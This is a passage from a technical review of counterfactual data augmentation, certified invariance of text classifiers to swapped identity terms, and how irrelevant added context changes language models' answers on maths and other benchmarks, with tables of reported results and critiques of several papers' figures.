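where e₁ and e₂ are independent noise terms with variance 1. Each feature has variance 2, and its covariance with the other feature and with the label is 1. Least squares therefore solves

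2w₁ + w₂ = 1, w₁ + 2w₂ = 1,

which gives both features a weight of 1/3.

Now give every example an edited twin with the opposite label, in which the editor has reversed the verb's contribution but left the numbers alone. Among the originals, x₂ has a covariance of 1 with the label, and among the twins it has a covariance of −1. In the combined data the average is zero, and the covariance between x₁ and x₂ is zero for the same reason. The equations become

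2w₁ = 1, 2w₂ = 0,

so the verbs get a weight of 1/2 and the numbers get none. The same arithmetic removes the weight on "horror" in film reviews. Nothing in the training data distinguishes a valid feature that editors happened not to change from an irrelevant one.

If each classifier predicts the label from the sign of its score, its accuracy is as follows:

| Test examples | Trained on originals | Trained on originals and verb edits |
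|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92% | 84% |
| Verb edited | 50% | 84% |
| Number edited | 50% | 16% |

The second classifier does well on the kind of edit it was trained on. When only the number changes, it repeats its answer to the original example, which is now usually wrong.

Joshi and He also consider a spurious feature that is as informative as all the valid features together during training but useless at test time. In this setting, incomplete edits produce a larger error than no edits if the edited features carry less than half of the valid signal. They report a threshold of about 77%, but their derivation omits a cross-term, and restoring it gives 50%.

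Their experiments on SNLI showed the same pattern. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits that only inserted words. This model got 79% of other insertion examples right, compared with 75% for a model trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. On examples where the edit added or removed a negation, it got 55% right and the ordinary model got 69%. This disadvantage largely disappeared when edits made up only a tenth of a training set of 7,000.

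Accuracy on MNLI rose when Joshi and He included more types of edit without enlarging the training set. Collecting more edits from the same source was less useful, and above about 2,000 examples ordinary pairs worked better than edited ones.

The crowdworkers' edits also strengthened a shortcut already present in the original data, the association between negation words and contradiction. On MNLI pairs that contained a negation word but were not contradictions, models trained with the edits were 55.7% accurate, compared with 63.3% for models trained on ordinary pairs. This could explain the poor result that Huang and colleagues found on their negation test.

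Less restrictive editing may help. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated edits that changed more of each review, and these trained better sentiment classifiers than minimal edits did. The number of edited examples also matters. In *CREST* (2023), adding generated examples equal to 4% of the IMDb data improved accuracy on every outside dataset, but when the share reached 85%, accuracy on those datasets began to fall.

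### Automatic label edits

In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, Wang and Culotta (2020) replaced the human editor with a dictionary of antonyms. Their method first selects the words with the largest weights in a sentiment classifier. It keeps a word if it can find two nearly identical contexts with opposite labels, one containing that word and the other a different high-weight word. For example, "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book" suggest that "amazing" and "boring" determine the sentiment. The method then replaces the words it kept with their antonyms throughout the training data and reverses the labels.

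The ordinary classifier was 10.6 to 37.4 percentage points less accurate on human-edited texts than on unedited ones. The table shows how far antonym edits closed this gap. It lists accuracy on human-edited texts, in percent.

| Test data | No edits in training | Words chosen automatically | Words chosen by annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full IMDb reviews | 61.5 | 74.4 | 85.7 |
| Single IMDb sentences | 60.5 | 66.0 | 72.6 |
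| Single sentences about Kindle books | 51.4 | 62.4 | 72.0 |

The largest gains, 12 to 24 points, required annotators to choose up to 285 words per dataset. Choosing the words automatically gained 5.5 to 13 points. But the annotators' list reduced accuracy on unedited Kindle sentences from 88.8% to 75.2%.

The classifier did not become invariant to the irrelevant words either. "Free" had a weight of −1.41 in the original Kindle classifier because it was common in negative reviews. With antonym edits, the weight was still −0.92. Reviews that contain none of the listed words get no edited copy, so "free" is still associated with negative opinions in those reviews.

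Language models can make more varied edits, but they need to be good at the task. In *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 to edit small training sets for the pretrained models BERT and BART. The edits raised sentiment accuracy by about 11 points but lowered the score by about 4 points on TACRED, where a model must identify the relation between two named things. GPT-3.5 was about 93% accurate on sentiment but scored 22% on TACRED. When editing a similar dataset, it often reversed the relation between the two things or described a relation involving something else.

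Checking the edits before training on them can improve the results. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) studies the sentiment expressed about particular aspects of a product or service. Classifiers trained without edits scored 62.8% on counterfactual test pairs. Training on edits from a prompt alone raised this to 68.7%, and training on edits that passed a validation step raised it to 74.6%. Accuracy on ordinary examples changed much less, from 87.2% without edits to 88.4% with validated edits.

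Other results from 2026 are mixed. *Macro* (2026) tested edits from several generation methods on two multilingual classification tasks. Only one method improved accuracy on both tasks, and another lowered it on both, by 0.8% and 2.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning had already achieved most of the possible improvement. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), edits in several languages improved robustness more than English edits alone. The English edits generally reduced robustness in one of the two set-ups. These studies measured accuracy, not flip rates. There is also little evidence about fine-tuning large language models. As late as October 2026, *COFFEQA* (2026) reported that counterfactual augmentation for this purpose had received limited attention.

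### How far does agreement extend?

*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) studies attribute edits. In its main example, a classifier diagnoses patients from clinical notes, and the unwanted attribute is the caregiver's writing style. The ideal training set would contain every patient's note as each caregiver would have written it, with the patient's diagnosis the same in every version.

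A language model asked to imitate a caregiver's writing style could also change a note's content. For example, if the caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure, the model might add false blood pressure readings to other patients' notes. The researchers therefore match patients on information such as medications and lab results before generating the alternative notes.

They also derive a bound on the classifier's error in data where caregiver and diagnosis are unrelated. With probability at least 1 − δ, this error is at most

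training error + √(log(1/δ)/N) + D + λ.

The training error includes the generated notes, and N is the number of original notes. D is the average distance between the distributions of generated notes and true counterfactual notes, and λ is the extra error that comes from optimising for the generated notes. More data shrinks the square root but does not correct a poor generator. Estimating D requires assuming that the recorded patient information accounts for all the confounding between caregiver and text.

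One experiment trained classifiers on CEBaB restaurant reviews selected so that mentioning the food was correlated with the rating, then tested them on data without this correlation. Accuracy was 64% at baseline, 75% after rewriting reviews with matched examples, and 62% after simply asking a language model for more examples. Neither the bound nor the experiment gives a flip rate.

A developer can run the classifier on both texts in each training pair to check that it gives them the same label, but this doesn't establish agreement on new pairs, which requires a held-out test. If the test pairs are a random sample from the same source, the kind of statistical bound described earlier can put an upper limit on the flip rate for that source. Pairs from different editors or a different generator would require a new test.

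Agreement is useful only if both texts in a pair should have the same label. In the human check of Ravuru and Srivastava's edits, six of 100 no longer had their original label. Training on those six with their original labels would teach a classifier to ignore a real change in meaning.

A classifier that gives the same score to both texts in every correct pair may still not be invariant, because the pairs can leave out some counterfactuals. An editor will probably turn a positive product review into a negative one and overlook the neutral version that applies to the sarcastic critics in Mouli and colleagues' example. A classifier trained only on the negative version can still score the neutral one differently.

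If the training data in that example contained neutral reviews, editing them would supply the missing link. Mouli and colleagues prove that the problem can persist even when every possible text is edited. They construct a causal model in which only a constant function is invariant, but a function with two different outputs still gives both texts the same output in every pair made from the most likely reading of each text. They recommend giving editors several plausible readings of a text, so that the training pairs also cover less likely counterfactuals.

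## Can invariance to swapped identity terms be proved?

A proof can guarantee that a classifier gives both texts in a new pair the same prediction, provided a swap set defines which texts must match. Training on edited pairs can't guarantee this. The proof is difficult because the number of versions of each text multiplies with every word that can change.

### Counterfactual token fairness

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes a toxicity classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% probability. The paper's definition of counterfactual token fairness rules out such differences.

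Let A be a list of identity terms. For two terms a and a′ from the list, the substitution function Φ_{a,a′} replaces every a in a text with a′ and every a′ with a. It returns nothing if the text contains neither term. Φ_A(x) is the set of all texts that these exchanges produce from x. A classifier f satisfies counterfactual token fairness with tolerance ε if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every x′ in Φ_A(x).

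For the two sentences above, the difference is 0.96.

Some swaps should change the prediction. For example, "That's so gay" is often an insult, but "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric. Their definition allows Φ to exclude them, but someone has to identify them first. Their heuristic was to focus on comments that human raters had labelled non-toxic, because most substitutions leave these comments non-toxic. But they note that a non-toxic comment about "black power" may become toxic if the phrase is changed to "white power".

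They compared three remedies. Blindness replaces every listed term with the same placeholder before the classifier sees the text. Augmentation adds swapped copies of the training comments with their original labels. Counterfactual logit pairing adds a penalty to the usual training loss J:

Σ_x J(f(x), y) + λ Σ_x E|g(x) − g(x′)|,

where y is the comment's label, x′ is a random swap of x, and g is the logit, the raw score that the classifier converts into a probability. Probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 correspond to logits of about 3.9 and −3.9, so this pair would add a penalty of 7.8λ.

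Garg and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on Wikipedia comments, with remedies that covered 35 identity terms. They measured how much the score changed on average when one of these terms replaced another in short comments from a different forum.

| Remedy | Average change, non-toxic comments | Average change, toxic comments | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
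| None | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Blindness | 0 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.155 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The zeros for blindness can be proved. Once the placeholder replaces both terms, the two sentences are the same string, so a deterministic classifier must give them the same score. This holds for every text and any network. But the guarantee doesn't make the classifier's predictions correct. With a threshold of 0.5, this one labels both harmless sentences toxic.

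Logit pairing gave both sentences a low score. Its measured average change was 0.002, but the definition concerns every swap. The average would be the same if one swap in 500 changed the score from 0 to 1 and the rest had no effect.

Overall performance hardly differed between the methods. However, among toxic comments that mentioned identity terms, the classifier with λ = 5 misclassified 83 that the original had classified correctly, and correctly classified only 20 that the original had misclassified. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric swap. Applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments did not solve this, because training still moved the vectors for the identity terms close together, so the classifier also stopped distinguishing between them in toxic comments.

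### When trying every version is a proof

Testing a model on every version of a text can prove invariance for that text. A comment with one identity term needs 50 runs if the list has 50 possible terms. If three terms can change independently, there are 50³ = 125,000 versions. Ten words with six options each give 6¹⁰, or about 60 million versions, which would take about 17 hours at a thousand runs per second.

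The count depends on which swaps the definition allows. Garg and colleagues exchange one pair of terms at a time, and each exchange must involve at least one term in the comment. A comment with three different identity terms therefore has only 144 swapped versions under their definition, out of the 125,000 possible combinations.

Exhaustive testing is also practical for some spelling errors. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, counted 2,951 versions of the sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." with up to three typos, each replacing a character with a neighbour on the keyboard. Longer texts soon have too many versions to test. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, let near-synonyms replace words throughout film reviews, and the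 median review had 10³¹ versions.

### Bounding all versions at once

Both groups used interval bound propagation, a method that other researchers had developed for images. It replaces each number inside the network with an interval guaranteed to contain that number's value for every version of the text.

If a word has six options, the calculation starts by finding the smallest and largest value of each coordinate among the six word vectors. These intervals form a box that contains all six vectors. Each layer then turns its input intervals into output intervals. In a weighted sum, for example, the upper bound uses the upper ends of inputs with positive weights and the lower ends of inputs with negative weights. When two uncertain numbers are multiplied, the smallest and largest possible results are among the four products of their endpoints.

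If the lowest possible score for the correct label at the last layer exceeds the highest possible score for every other label, no combination of swaps can change the prediction. This check takes about as long as running the network twice. The same intervals could certify token fairness for one text, since the value of f can't differ between two versions by more than the width of its interval.

A failed certificate does not mean that a harmful swap exists. Suppose a swapped word can give an input x any value in [0.2, 0.4], and a classifier predicts "not toxic" when

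ReLU(x) − x + 0.05

is positive. ReLU is a common network operation that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Since x is always positive here, ReLU(x) = x and the score is always 0.05. Interval arithmetic, however, bounds each term separately. ReLU(x) lies in [0.2, 0.4] and −x lies in [−0.4, −0.2], so the method places the score in [−0.15, 0.25]. The lower bound is negative, and the certificate fails although the property holds. A score of −0.15 would require x to be 0.2 in one term and 0.4 in the other.

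The box around the word vectors causes a second kind of error because it contains points that correspond to no word. If the only two possible words have vectors (0, 1) and (1, 0), their box includes (1, 1). The score 1.5 − x₁ − x₂ is 0.5 for both words but −0.5 at (1, 1).

If the rules allow at most δ substitutions, a box around the whole sentence is especially loose, since it includes versions in which every word or character has changed. Huang and colleagues use a tighter shape, with one corner at the original sentence x₀ and another at x₀ + δ(p − x₀) for each version p that has one substitution. A sentence with δ substitutions is the average of δ of these corners, so it lies inside the shape.

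### Training a network so that the proof succeeds

Interval bounds are often too loose for an ordinary network. Jia and colleagues therefore train the network to make its own bounds tighter, by minimising

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the loss over all swaps.

They start with very small boxes and enlarge them during training. They also train a layer that rearranges the word vectors so that each set of substitutes fits its box more closely. Huang and colleagues use a similar loss.

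Jia and colleagues compared training methods by attacking each classifier with substitutions chosen to cause errors. The table gives the percentage of examples each classifier still got right.

| Training | IMDb film reviews | SNLI sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 41 |
| With randomly substituted copies | 35 | 71 |
| With interval bounds | 75 | 75 |

Augmentation came much closer to matching certified training on SNLI, where the attack could change only the second sentence of each pair. This leaves fewer possible versions, so random copies cover a larger share of them. An attack can miss a damaging substitution, so the first two rows may overstate robustness. Interval bounds can prove that a particular review has no damaging substitution.

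### Does certified training make a classifier fairer?

These certificates cover synonym swaps, and a synonym list may leave out the swaps that matter for fairness. In *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) found that the list used by Jia and colleagues included "girls" and "women" as substitutes for "girl", but not "boy". A classifier certified for this list could still change its prediction when the gender changes.

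Pruksachatkun and colleagues trained convolutional networks with interval bounds, first using the synonym list and then adding gender pairs such as "he" and "she". They trained the networks to detect toxic comments and to identify people's occupations from their biographies. They measured unfairness by adding up the differences between each group's rates and the overall rates, using true and false positive rates for toxicity, as in equalized odds, and only true positive rates for occupation.

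| Training | Toxicity: performance | Toxicity: unfairness | Occupations: performance | Occupations: unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.957 | 0.508 | 0.787 | 0.131 |
| Interval bounds, synonyms | 0.913 | 0.184 | 0.743 | 0.127 |
| Interval bounds, synonyms and gender pairs | 0.947 | 0.237 | 0.749 | 0.104 |

Certified training reduced unfairness on both tasks but also lowered performance somewhat. Adding the gender pairs reduced unfairness further on the occupation task but increased it on the toxicity task. The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned BERT with SAFER, a certification method based on random word substitutions.

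They attribute this to the added pairs covering only men and women, whereas the toxicity measure also covered sexual orientation and non-binary gender. This could explain why the pairs didn't help the other groups, but not why the total became worse than with synonyms alone. The measure may be part of the reason. Pruksachatkun and colleagues point out that a classifier with a true positive rate of zero for every group would get a perfect score on the true-positive part of the measure. Some of the apparent improvement from synonym training could therefore come from the classifier flagging fewer comments of every kind.

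The reduction in unfairness also doesn't prove that the classifiers ignore gender words, because a group measure can't establish invariance. If each identity term appears only in its own set of contexts, as in an example from Garg and colleagues, a classifier can label every real comment correctly yet mislabel all of them once the terms are swapped.

### Certificates for small transformers

Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, certify transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They enclose the possible word vectors in a zonotope, which is the set of points

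c + β₁g₁ + … + β_q g_q, with every β between −1 and 1.

Here c is the centre and each g is a direction in which the vector can move. Unlike separate intervals, a zonotope can use the same β in several quantities to record that they change together. In the ReLU example, x = 0.3 + 0.1β. ReLU leaves x unchanged, the two copies of 0.1β cancel, and the score is exactly 0.05. If x could also be negative, the method would have to enclose the bent output of ReLU in a larger zonotope, and the resulting approximation errors can build up from layer to layer.

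Chen and colleagues' main test used US census records rewritten as sentences, with phrases such as "sex is male" and "relationship is Husband". The classifiers predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Before training the classifiers, Chen and colleagues trained the word vectors to place gender words close together, then froze those vectors.

For each of 50 sentences, a search found the largest radius at which the prediction could still be certified. A radius of ε means that every coordinate of every word vector can move by up to ε without changing the predicted label. A sentence passed if its radius was at least 0.0003, the largest distance from "male" or "female" to any of its 50 nearest words. The two classifiers were both 88% accurate, but the one with eight transformer blocks passed on 90% of the sentences and the one with ten blocks on 12%.

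The larger classifier, with ten blocks, may score low because it responds to gender, or because the bounds have become too loose to prove that it doesn't. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and count every failed proof against the classifier. Enumeration could show which explanation is right. Replacing "male" with each of 50 alternatives takes 50 runs, and a sentence that also contains "Husband" would need 2,500. Enumeration is feasible here because a census sentence has far fewer gender words than a film review has words with synonyms, and it is impossible for reviews because they have too many combinations.

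### Which gender terms does the certificate cover?

Choosing a swap set by nearness in the vector space is unreliable. The 50 words nearest to "female" include "deer", "lion" and "busch", but Chen and colleagues inspected the lists and judged the number of words without a gendered meaning to be negligible. Unnecessary words are less serious than missing swaps, since they only make the test stricter and don't invalidate a certificate.

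The threshold of 0.0003 comes from distances measured from "male" and "female", but other gender words are further apart, with a distance of 0.0004 between "man" and "woman" and 0.0006 between "husband" and "wife". "Husband" occurs in the census sentences. According to the published radii for the eight-block classifier, 45 of the 50 sentences pass at 0.0003 but only 39 at 0.0006, though rounding could change these counts by a sentence or two. The 90% score may therefore include sentences for which nobody has proved that replacing "Husband" with "Wife" leaves the prediction unchanged.

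The paper is also inconsistent about the source of the 50 sentences. Its definition of the score refers to a held-out test set, and the captions call the sentences held-out, but the account of the experiment describes a random selection from the training set. This doesn't affect the proof for any one sentence, but if the sentences did come from the training set, 90% may be too high an estimate for new sentences, because a classifier may be more stable on the examples it learned from.

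Much of the result came from moving the vectors for the gender words closer together. Without this step, "male" and "female" were 0.758 apart, and no sentence passed verification. With it, they were 0.0003 apart in a space whose coordinates ranged from about −1.7 to 1.7, so the classifier received almost the same input for either word. Giving both words exactly the same vector would have made it unable to distinguish them, with no need for a verifier.

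Chen and colleagues also tried to certify that a toxicity classifier's prediction stays the same when one toxic term replaces another. The classifier passed on half of the 50 sentences. Their examples of toxic terms include "gay", which Garg and colleagues wanted a classifier to stop associating with toxicity. A verifier does not check whether the swap set is well chosen, so a valid proof can guarantee invariance across terms that should not be grouped together.

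### Why larger language models are difficult to certify

Chen and colleagues used word vectors of eight numbers each, compared with 768 in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They left out BERT because they considered it too large to verify.

Much of the difficulty comes from attention, the mechanism through which a transformer combines information from different words. For each word, called the query, an attention head scores the other words and takes a weighted average of what they contribute. Along any one direction, its output is

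Σ_j e^{s_j} h_j / Σ_j e^{s_j},

where s_j is the score of word j and h_j is its contribution. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that the worst case for a single head is easy to compute exactly when the possible substitutions form a list.

The idea is that the output exceeds a value r only if

Σ_j e^{s_j}(h_j − r) > 0.

When the query is fixed, each term in this sum depends on a single word, so an evaluator can choose the worst option for each word separately. For ten words with six options each, this takes 60 evaluations per value of r instead of 60 million. If the query can also change, the evaluator repeats the calculation for each possible query.

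Replacing the list with boxes makes the exact problem much harder. Ataei proves that if the query can vary too, finding the worst case over boxes is NP-hard even for two words, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. The exact method for lists doesn't extend directly to a whole transformer, because after the first layer each vector depends on several words, and the method can no longer choose the worst option for each word separately.

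Practical verifiers therefore approximate. Those that bound one operation at a time add up worst cases that may not be able to occur together, as in the ReLU example. Ataei's method treats the operations in a head jointly. On GPT-2 small, it gave tighter bounds than the usual approach for every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty. These bounds apply to small changes in the vectors entering individual heads and do not certify GPT-2's predictions.

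Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, tighten the bounds on the products inside attention. If q and k are both between 0 and 1, then qk is at most q and at most k. The smaller of the two is the better bound, but carrying both options through every product would make the number of cases grow exponentially. Liu and colleagues instead write the smaller one as q − ReLU(q − k), which lets them use existing approximations for ReLU. This made the bounds more precise on most of their tests, which used ten small models trained for sentiment analysis. They describe transformer verification as still "at a very early stage".

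Other recent work on word substitutions still uses older, simpler networks. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) bounds both how fast a network's output changes with its input and how much that rate varies. Its training method improved certified accuracy by up to 23.4% over earlier methods on convolutional networks and on LSTMs, which read a text one word at a time.

### A statistical alternative

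*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives a statistical bound for large language models instead of a proof. Its method, LLMCert-B, draws sets of prompts that differ only in the demographic group, and an automatic detector checks the model's responses to each set for bias. The method then uses the number of sets without detected bias to calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval, a range that contains the true probability of an unbiased result with at least the stated confidence. If all n sets pass, the 95% interval runs from 0.025^(1/n) to 1. With 50 sets this is about [0.929, 1], so the model could still fail on about 7% of prompt sets. Raising the lower limit to 0.99 would take 368 passes in a row. The result also depends on the detector, which agreed with human judgements of gender bias in 76% of cases. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language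 Models* (2026) applies the same kind of interval to harmful responses, where the lower bound on their probability is zero if none appear.

### Unlisted terms, other inputs and indirect cues

An exact guarantee for listed terms can leave a large difference between those terms and others. Garg and colleagues kept "Christian" off their training list of identity terms. Their blind classifier gave "Some people are Jewish" and "Some people are Muslim" the same toxicity score, 0.61, but gave "Some people are Christian" 0.16. Blindness nearly doubled the difference between the Jewish and Christian versions, from 0.24 in the original classifier to 0.45. Across 12 held-out terms, the average change in score after a swap was 0.091 in the original classifier, 0.090 with blindness and 0.076 with the strongest logit pairing.

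Certificates from enumeration, intervals or zonotopes also cover only the texts that someone has checked. If an author adds a sentence to a certified review, the evaluator has to repeat the calculation. Blindness avoids this limitation because its proof doesn't depend on the rest of the text, but it works only for terms that the software recognises and replaces.

Even when a model is proved invariant to swapped identity terms, other words can reveal the attribute, as a mention of tacos can reveal the cuisine. Garg and colleagues give the pair "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple". Swapping only the identity term in the first sentence gives "Jews go to church", so a certificate for that swap doesn't cover "Jews go to temple".

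## How does irrelevant added context change a language model's answers?

A certificate for word substitutions does not cover added sentences. Language models often receive added text, much of it irrelevant to the answer, because users paste in whole emails, search tools return documents, and chat programs resend the earlier conversation with each new question.

Let a\*(q) be the correct answer to a question q. A piece of added text c is irrelevant context for q if

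a\*(q + c) = a\*(q).

A model f should satisfy f(q + c) = f(q) for every question q and every irrelevant context c. Whether c is irrelevant depends on q. For example, knowing that five of the kiwis Oliver picked were small doesn't help count his kiwis, but it does help count the large ones.

Taken literally, the definition also covers helpful text. Adding "Germany's capital city is Berlin" to a question about the German capital does not change the correct answer, but a model that would otherwise have answered "Munich" should change its answer. Some experiments therefore also require that c not help with the answer.

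### Stable accuracy can hide changed answers

Most experiments report a model's accuracy with and without the added text. Suppose a model answers four questions:

| Correct answer | Model's answer to the question alone | Model's answer with added text |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 30 | 30 | 25 |
| 7 | 9 | 7 |
| 40 | 38 | 44 |

Accuracy is 50% in both cases, but three of the four answers changed. The change in accuracy is the share of answers that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong, so the two can cancel out. If accuracy falls by 10 percentage points, at least 10% of the answers changed. If it stays at 95%, at most 10% changed, but if it stays at 50%, all of them could have changed.

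A model can also give the same answer with and without the added text but reason differently, for example by checking its work in only one case. As with other edits, an evaluator needs repeated samples, and ideally a paraphrase baseline, before attributing a difference to the added text.

### One extra sentence in a maths problem

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) used templates to add one irrelevant sentence to problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The added sentence compares Jessica's age twenty years ago with that of Claire's father.

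The resulting dataset, GSM-IC, has 58,052 examples. OpenAI's code-davinci-002, prompted to reason step by step, answered 72.4% of the tested examples correctly. But it solved only 6% of the problems every time, across all the insertions that Shi and colleagues tested. The 6% figure is closer to a measure of invariance, because a single failure is enough to violate invariance.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates whose names and numbers can vary. For a version called GSM-NoOp, they added statements that are harder to dismiss because they look relevant, though they don't affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis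 and answered 185.

The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the models, all from 2024.

| Model | Without the added statement | With the added statement |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Accuracy generally did not recover when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem, all without the extra statement, although these examples helped some of the weaker models considerably. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and turn statements into operations without understanding them.

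### Was the added statement really irrelevant?

Some published failures are more clearly mistakes than others. In one problem, a shopper asks what to pay now, and the added statement is that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview plainly erred by calculating the bill at last year's prices. Another problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39 instead of $60. A careful person might do the same, because the word "if" suggests that the donation matters.

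*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a new version of the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. GSM-NoOp was not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new distracting statements for 1,000 problems, and 945 were usable. Across all 945, accuracy fell almost as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of them as truly irrelevant. On those, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, and none of the drops was statistically significant.

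Both experiments tested the version of GPT-4o that was current when the original paper came out. Its recovery must therefore come from differences in the questions, not from progress in AI since 2024. Ambiguous wording probably explains part of the original drop.

The size of that part is harder to determine. The filter removed a statement that some of a player's three-point baskets were two-pointers, which does change the score. But it also removed a statement about a bag's weight last season, while keeping one about a worker's days off in an earlier month. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the statements and a second auditor, Claude Opus, kept 36%, and the two agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. A model that tends to use a statement it should ignore may also label that statement ambiguous, in which case the filter removes the questions on which models fail. The 117 questions are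 also too few to rule out a drop of several points.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, likewise leave the judgement to language models. One model adds a condition, and four further steps check it, including whether it changes the reasoning needed. In one example, the model adds the number of slices in a medium pizza to a problem about large and small pizzas. Yang, Li and colleagues criticise templates for producing distractions that are too easy to spot, such as the humidity in a pet shop. Their own conditions are more natural, but the checks don't prove that each one leaves the answer unchanged.

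### Distractors that cannot affect the answer

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, can prove that the context they add is irrelevant because they build each problem from a graph. Every node is a quantity, and an arrow from one quantity to another means the second is calculated from the first. Their software chooses a path of calculations that leads to the answer, then adds distractor nodes. Arrows may run from the solution path to a distractor but never back. The answer depends only on quantities whose arrows lead to it, so no distractor can affect it.

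One problem asks how many meat markets there are. A campus has three shops of one kind, a science park has one more than that, and there are four times as many meat markets as shops in the science park. One distractor gives the number of shops on a different campus, and another gives the sum of the three quantities above.

The benchmark, GSM-DC, varies the number of distractors from 1 to 15 and the number of reasoning steps from 2 to 5, with 100 problems for each combination. It scores the reasoning separately from the answer, using step accuracy, which is the share of solutions in which every equation is correct and uses only quantities the model has already defined. On five-step problems, increasing the number of distractors from 1 to 15 lowered Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy from 43% to 19% and GPT-4.1's from 26% to 2%.

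Yang, Huang and colleagues summarise these curves by saying the error rate grows roughly as m^δ, where m is the number of distractors. They report δ ≈ 0.11 at two steps and 0.49 at five for Grok-3-Beta, and conclude that longer problems make models more sensitive to distraction. But an exponent of 0.49 would multiply the error rate by 3.8 between one distractor and fifteen. The published accuracies imply that it rises from 57% to 81%, a factor of only 1.4, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.13. Because of this mismatch, the reported exponents are a poor guide to how much depth matters.

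The final answers were less affected than the steps, so GPT-4.1's step accuracy of 2% does not mean that 98% of its answers were wrong. One reason for the difference may be that the problems use arithmetic modulo 5, which keeps only the remainder after division by five. That leaves five possible answers, so a random guess is right one time in five.

### Documents, chat histories and near misses

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) looked beyond school maths, adding text to 11 existing benchmarks that cover questions about documents, reasoning, alignment and tool use. The added text was a random document, a random conversation between a user and a chatbot, or a "hard negative", which a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table shows average scores.

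| Model | No added text | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, comes from the last row. These averages are harmonic means, which give most weight to the lowest scores. The distilled Llama model's score on one test of tool use fell from 10.2 to 0.8, which accounts for most of the change in its average. The ordinary mean of the same 11 scores fell by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the ordinary mean fell by 29%, compared with 38% for the harmonic mean.

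The effect also varies widely between tasks. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell only from 87.7 to 83.2 on AIME25, which contains competition maths problems, but from 87.3 to 37.4 on Musique, where the model must combine facts from several documents. A distractor that resembles those documents may conflict with them. Lee and colleagues filtered out distractors that helped with the answer, but they don't describe a check for distractors that changed the answer or made the question ambiguous. Some of the loss on such tasks could therefore have the same cause as in GSM-NoOp.

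On BBQ, a test for social bias in answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 94.0 to 90.0 with a random document, 84.0 with a random chat and 60.5 with hard negatives. The paper also argues that random text is enough to cause misalignment, but the evidence it cites is the fall to 60.5, which comes from the hard negatives.

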